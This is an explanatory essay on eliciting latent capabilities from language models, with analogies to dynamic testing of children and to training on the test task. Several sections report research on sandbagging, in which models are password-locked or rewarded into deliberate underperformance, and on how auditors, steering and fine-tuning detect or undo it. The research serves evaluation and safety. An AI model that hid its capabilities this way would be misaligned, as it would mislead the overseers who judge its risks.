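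Developers describe some of their elicitation in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed by November 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in the cyber tests and, in some tests related to biological and other weapons, results that count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. These details are useful, but readers can't tell from them whether the model would have done better with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of scores against budget, along with the rules for attempts and feedback, so that readers can see whether scores were still rising when the test stopped.

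Earlier reports show how much can depend on such details. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of METR's research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Both of DeepMind's figures are valid, since the first is what a user can expect from one attempt and the second is closer to what a user can get by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result.

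## Models trained to hide a skill, as a test of elicitation

Better elicitation raised scores in many of these tests, but nobody could tell how much ability it still missed, because an ordinary model's true capability is unknown. Researchers therefore train models to hide a skill that the researchers can measure. The model learns to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Its score with the password shows what it can do, and the researchers test whether other methods can reach that score without the password.

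A skill like this is latent, meaning that the model already has it but a given test doesn't bring it out. The password must not supply the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use translation as an example. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator fairly tests whether it knows French, but including a French dictionary in the prompt doesn't. A meaningless password can't teach programming, so a model that writes working programs only when the prompt contains one must have had the skill already.

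Greenblatt and colleagues use artificial failures because they know of few natural ones. In one natural case, other researchers found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Locked models also stand in for a possible future problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write that today's models probably couldn't do this undetected unless trained to, but they don't claim to be certain.

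### One demonstration was often enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked open models with about 7 billion parameters. Without the password, each model copied the answers of a weaker one. They then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers, and never used the password. These were the four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed | Score reached |
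|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 3,837 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Solve a mathematics problem | 12,500 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explain what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Few | Well below the score with the password |
| Answer multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

On every task except MMLU, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because a single-letter answer gives the model much less information than a whole program or proof does.

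One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed a skill that was already there. The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on the weaker model's own answers, which shouldn't have helped. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a little of the recovery may come from training disturbing the lock, whatever answers it uses.

The models' explanations of faulty programs stayed well below the known level, probably because the models couldn't imitate the demonstrations closely. They recovered nearly all of the skill when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the researchers had used to build the lock, but an outside tester wouldn't have access to that model.

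Poor demonstrations also held scores back. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own known level, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that this result weakens the conclusions of such tests. Testing whether a model exceeds the best human experts poses a similar difficulty, since nobody can write demonstrations at that level.

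If testers can't write good answers but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults. Reinforcement learning did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model rarely produced a right answer. Training first on mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps.

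### Measuring how much comes back

Because the researchers know the true level, they can calculate the share of the hidden skill that a method recovers:

share recovered = (elicited − locked) / (true − locked)

"Locked" is the score without the password, "true" is the score with it, and "elicited" is the score after the method is applied. A share of 0 means that the method recovered nothing, and 1 means that it recovered as much as the password does. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked Llama-3-8B so that the password raised its score on science questions by 82 percentage points. Fine-tuning without the password recovered about 75 of those 82 points, a share of about 92%.

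The formula can give credit for guessing if the lock makes a model answer wrongly more often than chance. Another of their models scored 85% normally and 4% when it had learned to underperform. Suppose a method destroyed both this habit and the model's knowledge, leaving it to guess among four options. It would score 25%, and the share recovered would be (25 − 4) / (85 − 4), or 26%, although the model would no longer know any of the answers. A useful check is whether the method also lowers the score with the password.

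The formula also treats the score with the password as the most the model can do, although better elicitation may exceed it.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared several methods of recovering hidden skills from locked models. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning worked on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering failed. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern that pushes the model towards a certain kind of answer. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning, although it requires access to the model's parameters and good answers to train on.

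This doesn't mean that prompting is enough for multiple-choice tests in general. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts, and they warn that their models are therefore a poor test of prompting. The same prompts may not work on models with stronger locks.

Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how it was done. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered well (unlocked) and when it underperformed (locked) to find a direction along which the two states differ. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the model about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, usually fails because it moves the model only 29% of the way, but setting it to +68 works.

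On multiple-choice questions, steering recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden skill in 11 locked models, about the same as fine-tuning (90 to 103%). In models that Hofstätter's group had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for a version of Gemma. On code, it recovered nearly all of the skill in three models built for programming but only 39% in a general one, whose programs also got worse when it had the password.

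The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite fair, however, because Le and colleagues used the password to find the unlocked state. Two to five examples were enough, and they could come from harmless school science even when the hidden skill was knowledge of dangerous biology. But a tester without the password needs some other example of the model doing its best, and when Le and colleagues worked entirely without the password, they recovered only about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which a tester is more likely to have than a password.

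Nor does fine-tuning always win. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested two of the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* and got these scores:

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of parameters | 39% | 21% |
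| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% |
| Adjusting a few selected internal components | 52% | 52% |

Results from full fine-tuning of the base model also varied widely across five runs. If the questions had four options, the instruct model's scores after fine-tuning were below chance, so probably either the lock was still working or the answers were unreadable.

The number of demonstrations may explain the conflict with earlier results. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues mention four and 16 in another of their experiments. If they used as few here, we would expect their result from Greenblatt's findings. A tester who fine-tunes once on a handful of multiple-choice answers and sees no improvement shouldn't conclude that the model has no hidden skill.

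### Training also helps models that hide nothing

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether a rise in a model's score after fine-tuning shows that the model had been hiding a skill. One team prepared five models, two of them locked. A second team had to find the locked ones without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

In the first phase, the second team couldn't train the models. They relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and judged only one of the five models correctly. The prompts misled the team because they often raised the scores of models with no lock at least as much as the scores of locked models. Even prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised scores.

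In the second phase, the team could fine-tune each model on a single correct demonstration of a task. This brought one locked model, Cedar, above its known level on every task they tried, and they identified it correctly. They didn't have time to train the other locked model, Oak, on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. A later check showed that one demonstration would have raised its score on them by 35 points.

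But some models with no lock also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the team still believed it was hiding something. An ordinary Llama model the team knew was honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions. It gained just as much on those questions from a demonstration of a programming task, so the training can't have worked by teaching it the answers. At the end of the second phase, the team had judged only two of the five models correctly.

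Oak's result shows why such gains are hard to interpret. The password raised the score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, so the share recovered is 35 / 13, or 2.7. The lock can account for at most 13 of the 35 points. The other 22 must have come from ordinary under-elicitation, from something the model learned, or from chance. Chance may have played a part because the team repeated the demonstration many times during training and kept the stage with the highest test score.

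On one task, the training clearly revealed the answer. The models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same replies, so a model could do well by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Most of the models reached nearly 100%, but that score is weak evidence of whether they could play against an opponent who varied the moves.

Testers who want to know what a model can do have little reason to care whether a real improvement comes from undoing a lock or from clearing up an ordinary misunderstanding of the task, since both bring the score closer to the model's capability. The distinction matters to someone investigating whether a model, or the company that trained it, hid a skill on purpose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks before measuring dangerous skills, and treat detecting sandbagging as a separate and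 harder problem.

The demonstrations should come from the task itself. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, though those separate locks were weaker to begin with. Training on a subject that had never been locked did much less. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations of almost any task helped Cedar, which was locked on many tasks, but demonstrations of other tasks had no effect on Oak's hacking score.

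### Artificial locks and natural failures

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers install the locks on purpose, usually with a short period of training at the end. A model's natural failure to show a skill may have other causes, and may be easier or harder to undo.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this objection. If a lock is easy to remove because it is a superficial change to a finished model, one present from the start of training should be harder to remove. They trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, but fine-tuning eventually unlocked them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was much simpler than programming.

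They concede that locked models differ from ordinary ones in other ways. A locked model has practised the hidden skill and follows a simple rule about when to show it. In an ordinary model, the skill may be less prominent, and the reasons it stays hidden may depend on the situation in complicated ways. Reinforcement learning may also work worse on natural failures, because an ordinary model might never happen to produce a good answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals, since those models might resist the training. But they add that a model that has to reason about whether to underperform may be easier to catch.

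Le and colleagues used rewards, rather than a password lock, to train a model to underperform. Their method recovered 99% of its hidden skill, so the approach isn't limited to password locks. However, the direction that separated the two internal states depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform. A direction they found in a model told to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to do so. Success with one kind of lock is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another kind, and even weaker evidence that it will work on failures nobody created deliberately.

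Some password-locked models are much harder to unlock than the first experiments suggested. *The Elicitation Game* included models with an added defence that disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. Taylor and colleagues report that steering fails on these models in particular. When Le and colleagues built one, their method recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the skill, because it did almost as well as ever with the password. On one of the models Hofstätter's group released, Le and colleagues' method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real figure was 35%.

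Locked models are most useful for finding out whether an elicitation method is too weak. Before relying on a method, testers could lock a copy of the model they are evaluating and have colleagues who don't know the password try to recover the skill. If the colleagues recover only 40% of it, a low score on the original model is poor evidence that it can't do the task. If they recover all of it, the testers have ruled out one way of missing a skill, but they would still need to address the others before arguing that the model is incapable. Because a password reveals only what the right prompt could have revealed, no experiment with one would have predicted GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on the buffer overflow tests, which depended on a scaffold with tools.

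## Skills still being learned: help and practice before the test

A password-locked model is known to have the hidden skill before anyone tries to recover it, but we can't assume this of most test-takers. A child who solves a puzzle after three hints, or a model that passes a test after thousands of practice questions, may have already had the skill or may have learned it from the hints or practice. While a skill is still developing, help and practice can add to it as well as reveal it.

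### Counting hints

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who, working alone, both solved problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. An ordinary test would give them the same score. With an adult's help, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help from someone more capable the zone of proximal development. It was four years for the first child and one year for the second.

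Psychologists call tests based on this idea dynamic tests. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes a common form, in which a child takes a test alone, receives training and then takes a second test. The first result is meant to show her actual level and the second her potential.

In *Dynamic assessment*, Campione and Brown (1985) presented another approach, called graduated prompts, in which the tester counts the hints a child needs. In a study that Roberta Ferrara published with them in 1986, children of about eight to eleven had to continue series of letters such as N G O H P I Q J. This one interleaves two runs of the alphabet, N O P Q and G H I J, so the next four letters are R K S L. When a child got stuck, the tester gave hints in a fixed order, from general to specific. The tester might first ask whether the problem was like an earlier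 one, then point out which letters belonged together, and finally give the answer away. Children who needed fewer hints got better scores.

The examiner then changed the problems, for instance by making a run go backwards through the alphabet, and counted the hints again. Children with higher IQ scores needed fewer hints to learn the patterns, and their advantage grew as the problems became less like the ones they had practised.

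In experiments with younger children, the same group found that the number of hints a child needed predicted how much the child would improve between unaided tests before and after the training. This held even after the researchers controlled for scores on conventional ability tests, and the hints needed on changed problems were especially informative. But both tests used the same kind of puzzle as the training, so the result is good evidence about who will learn that puzzle and much weaker evidence about who will do well at school.

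The National Center on Improving Literacy's *What is dynamic assessment and why does it matter* (2025) summarises work by Petersen and colleagues, who gave kindergarten children a dynamic test of decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds. The test took about three minutes per child and predicted reading problems in the second to fifth grades more accurately than ordinary tests did. It also reduced the ordinary tests' bias towards flagging too many Hispanic children as at risk. A likely reason is that children who haven't been taught the letters get the same low scores on an ordinary test as children who find letters hard to learn. The difference shows only after someone teaches both groups for a few minutes.

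Critics doubt how much the extra information helps. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* notes that teaching and feedback are hard to standardise, so two examiners may in effect give different tests. It accepts that there is some evidence that dynamic tests have predictive value, but finds less evidence that children benefit from them, and questions whether knowing how much support a child needed improves a school's predictions of her grades. There is even less support for the hope that dynamic tests would identify faulty thinking processes that teachers could then correct. Training sometimes improves such processes in the laboratory, but the gains have seldom carried over to the classroom.

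The hint count is also a crude measure. A child who needed only the third hint receives the same score as one who needed all three, because the examiner always starts with the first. The hints also teach, so the child's ability changes slightly during the test.

### Support and degrees of knowledge

The psychologist Kurt Fischer concluded that a child has no single level of skill. In his experiments, children acted out stories about characters who were nice or mean to one another. A seven-year-old could often act out a complex story well after an adult had demonstrated it. When the adult asked a few minutes later for the best story the child could make up, the child produced a much simpler one. Fischer called the level without support "functional" and the level with support "optimal", and he regarded both as real facts about the child.

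The optimal level may overstate the child's ability, because acting out a story she has just seen is partly a test of memory. But the drop afterwards suggests that the demonstration had not taught her to build complex stories. If it had, she should have kept some of that ability after it ended.

Yuko Munakata, a developmental psychologist, proposed that knowledge comes in degrees, and that a weak form of it is enough for an easy task but not for a hard one. On this view, a child who passes one test and fails a harder one has only part of the skill. Accounts based on a hidden skill, by contrast, usually treat knowledge as something a child either has or lacks, and attribute the failure to some other demand of the test.

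In one card game, three-year-olds first sort pictures by colour and then have to switch to sorting them by shape. Many keep sorting by colour, yet point to the right pile when the experimenter asks, "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" Munakata and Benjamin Yerys (2001) found that this apparent gap between knowing the new rule and following it depended on the question being easier than the sorting. The question mentions only the shape, but the child has to sort a truck that is also red. When they asked about red trucks instead, the children answered about as poorly as they sorted.

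That result doesn't settle the matter, because mentioning the colour also brings back the temptation to follow the old rule. Nicholas Cepeda and Munakata (2007) later avoided this problem by timing children's answers to questions that involved no conflict. Children who failed to switch rules answered more slowly than children who switched. If they had known the new rule just as well and lacked only self-control, they should have been as fast when nothing was tempting them. This comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise equally quick.

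Graded knowledge therefore predicts some things that a hidden skill does not:

- A child who passes only the easy version should show signs of weakness even there, such as slow answers or more errors after a delay.
- Practice that strengthens the knowledge should carry her through harder versions one after another, although their other demands stay the same. If the skill were already complete, only fewer demands or better self-control would help.

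In the formula with ability, difficulty and demand, Munakata's claim means that the harder format often adds difficulty where the tester believes it adds only demand. If so, passing the easy version shows that the child has enough of the skill for that version, and a tester who reports that the child "really" has the skill overstates the result.

### Giving every model the same practice

Language models also differ in how much practice they have had before a test. Developers may mix exam-style questions into the training text, or choose the text by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from cheating, because the model never sees the actual test questions. They also think it is impossible to prevent, and propose giving every model the same practice before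 comparing them.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report using knowledge of the test tasks in training. After adjusting for the computation used to train each model, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems.

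Then they fine-tuned all the models. Before MMLU, each model practised on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and before GSM8K on about 600,000 mathematics problems. It went through each set three times. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gaps almost disappeared. The table also includes two other tests, which the researchers ran in two formats:

| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after the same practice |
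|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, pick a letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, most probable text | 0.8 | not needed |
| ARC-Challenge, pick a letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, most probable text | 0.1 | not needed |
| HellaSwag, pick a letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, most probable text | 1.2 | not needed |

Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the practice, so it didn't erase every difference between models. The researchers also created a gap on purpose by letting copies of the older models practise, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. After both groups had practised further, the gap was 0.6 points on each test.

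For MMLU, there is good evidence that practice mostly revealed knowledge the models already had. When the researchers instead counted the option whose text a model gave the highest probability as its answer, older models did about as well as newer ones without any practice. The older models evidently had as much knowledge but were worse at answering with a letter. Leaked questions can't easily explain the newer models' lead in the letter format, since they would have helped in both formats.

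GSM8K has no such second format in the study, and 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model a lot. The result therefore shows that older models can catch up when they get the same practice, but not that they could already do the mathematics. That distinction hardly matters for a fair comparison. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own work should care more about the scores after practice, while one that will use the model as it comes should look at the scores before.

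The practice also changed when an ability seemed to appear. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance and models above some size suddenly do better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated where this happened on MMLU, using only the older models and measuring size by the number of arithmetic operations in training:

| Practice questions | Training computation at which models begin to beat chance |
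|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

After practice on 64,000 questions, models with about a twenty-third of the computation scored above chance. Scores also rose more smoothly with computation, which means the task format had caused some of the apparent suddenness. A forecaster could have predicted the larger models' results from those of the smaller ones.

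Later researchers applied the same method to rankings, which often change from one test to another even when the tests are closely related. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning every model first makes the rankings agree, and describes a reinforcement learning version that needs no separate training data. With this version, models ranked much more consistently across GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test. Because the method adapts models at test time, the researchers also checked held-back questions in case the models had merely adjusted to the test set. Agreement between two rankings is a good sign, but both could still favour the same models for the wrong reason.

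### Rare tasks that small models never learn

Equal practice before a test can't make up for everything that happened in training. Some tasks appear constantly in the training text and others hardly ever, and larger models learn some of the rare ones that smaller models miss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

They began with simple networks that had to learn 32 tasks at once. In their analysis, a task consists of features, and a feature's usefulness is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps solve it. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones.

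Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%. In each task, the features contribute in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features then have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network with room for only four features will learn nothing lasting about the rare task, however long it trains, but one with room for five will begin to learn it.

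The small network could learn the rare task if the common tasks weren't competing for the same capacity. Each rare example changes the network a little, but the common examples that follow undo the change before the next rare one. A large network has mostly finished learning the common tasks, so common examples disturb it less and the changes from rare examples build up.

To see whether real language models behave this way, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and added two invented tasks to the training text. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and could apply them to pairs they had never seen. Grouping the same number of examples into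 bigger clusters, with longer gaps between them, made learning worse.

The researchers also looked inside the models for the structure that a successful model uses to solve each task, such as the hidden order of the tokens. Smaller models had less of this structure. They did badly because they largely lacked the skill, so an easier format would have revealed little. This differs from Hu and Frank's study, where an easier format revealed skill in the OLMo checkpoints that a harder one had hidden.

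The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues don't present their explanation as the only reason size helps. They suggest that including more examples of a wanted task might be cheaper than building a larger model. Test timing also matters, because the smaller of the simple networks briefly learned the rare task after each cluster of examples and then lost it. Testing them straight after practice would have shown a skill they didn't keep.

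### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training raises scores, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent:

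pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@128 of 92%. In the following invented example, a model faces two problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 96% |
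| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times as good for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can make 128 attempts and recognise a right answer, because that many attempts are no longer enough to solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

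With so many attempts, some right answers in mathematics will be lucky. The researchers therefore read the working for problems that the original model had solved, but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 such problems on GSM8K, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. On a harder competition, the same was true of five out of six, after they had set aside one unclear case. The programming results support the same conclusion more directly, because it is nearly impossible for a program to pass a set of tests by luck.

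Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models new ways of reasoning. The original model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Other researchers dispute the general claim. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that after much longer reinforcement learning, a small model could solve some kinds of problem that its original version failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what it learned. Models from the Qwen, Llama and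 DeepSeek families improved on both pass@1 and pass@256.

The curriculum result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the new material comes from a teacher, as in distillation. It shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can add skills, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add by itself. The Nvidia result is a more direct challenge. Yue and colleagues tested particular training methods on open models, and they expect that larger-scale training or better exploration might do more.

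Part of the dispute comes from the measure, because pass@k has no natural limit on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.1% fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a problem that looks newly solvable at 256 attempts may turn out to have been solvable already at 10,000. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody would call that a skill. Researchers have to decide how rare a success can be and still count as evidence of a skill, and reasonable people will choose different thresholds.

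Greater reliability on each step can also amount to a new ability on a longer task, because errors compound, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing 50 steps without an error from about 0.5% to 61%. Reinforcement learning may not have taught the model any single step it couldn't already do, but a user who gives it 50-step jobs will see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Whether training "adds skills" therefore depends on whether the task is a single step or the whole job.

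### Telling revealing from teaching

When a score rises after practice, the amount of practice is a rough guide to whether it taught the skill or only revealed it. Two questions about apples and balls can't have taught Setoh's toddlers what a false belief is, and a single solved problem can't have taught the password-locked models to program. A gradual rise over hundreds of thousands of worked solutions could easily come from teaching. But locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations on multiple-choice questions even though they already had the knowledge, while one demonstration was enough to give away the winning moves at noughts and crosses.

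A comparison model that lacks the skill gives better evidence. Suppose a model's score rises from 10% to 60% after practice on mathematics problems. The tester gives the same practice to a similar model that also starts at 10% but whose training text contained almost no mathematics. If that model reaches 60%, the practice is enough to teach the skill, and the first model's gain is no evidence of what it could do before. If the second model reaches only 25%, a rough estimate is that teaching accounts for 15 of the first model's 50-point gain and the other 35 points come from something it already had.

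That something may be knowledge that makes the skill quick to learn, rather than the skill itself. Such knowledge let one of Vygotsky's children work four years ahead with help, while the other worked only one year ahead. A good comparison model should therefore match the first model in everything but the skill, which is easier with small models that researchers train themselves than with a commercial one.

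The tester can also look at tasks that the model hasn't practised. If practice on multiple-choice questions about law raises the biology score as much as the law score, the model must have learned how to answer such questions, since law questions don't teach biology. The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fit this pattern: practice on one collection of questions also closed the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. If only the law score rises, the model has probably learned either some law or the answers to some of the questions.

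Improvement that carries over to new problems doesn't prove that the child had the skill before she was helped, though. A child who learns from hints that two runs of letters can interleave will solve series with letters she has never practised, even if she didn't know the rule an hour earlier. Her success on new series shows that she learned a rule and not a list of answers. To find out whether she knew the rule beforehand, the examiner needs either to compare her with children who don't know it or to have given her an easier test before the hints.

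Testers of AI systems have an advantage here. Each examination changes a child, because the child can't unlearn a hint, but a tester with access to a model's parameters can copy the model, train each copy on a different kind of practice, and still have the original. Help that exists only in the prompt, such as worked examples, doesn't change the parameters, so the tester can remove it and see how the model does without it, much as Fischer did when he asked children for a story of their own.

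Practice will often both reveal ability a model already has and teach it more. A model that half knows a method may need a few examples to use it at all and thousands more to use it reliably, and there may be no point where revealing stops and teaching begins. Munakata's account would predict this.

### When the skill could show up

A latent skill can appear as soon as someone finds a better way to test for it. GPT-4 Turbo went from 2% to 71% on the buffer overflow problems without any change to the model, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier low scores. A developer who suspects that a model has a dangerous latent skill should therefore plan safeguards as if the model had it, and work on elicitation now.

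If the skill is still developing, better prompts will bring out only the part that exists. Further training, a larger model or practice will develop it more, and the developer needs to forecast when the skill will be strong enough to matter. In an invented example, a developer tests successive versions of a model every three months with the same questions, tools and practice. The success rate rises from 5% to 12% and then to 27%, an increase of about 1 in log odds each time. If that trend continues, the next version will succeed 50% of the time and the one after it 73%. A developer that wants stronger safeguards in place at 50% has about three months to build them.

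Three measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, and the rate can change when the developer alters the training data. The developer should test more often as the score approaches the limit, and again whenever it trains a larger model, which may learn a task that was too rare for the old one to learn. The developer must also keep the practice before each test the same, or it may mistake growing familiarity with the format for growing skill. Anyone who compared the older and newer models on MMLU without further checks would have made this error.

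Pass@k can serve as an early warning. If Yue and colleagues are right about ordinary reinforcement learning, it could make a model dependably solve a problem that the model now solves in 2% of attempts, and the developer can identify such problems before training. A model that fails hundreds of times in a row is less likely to gain the skill through reinforcement learning, but training on a stronger model's solutions could still teach it. Anyone who can query the stronger model can get those solutions, so the forecast has to cover what other people might do with the weaker model as well as the developer's own plans.
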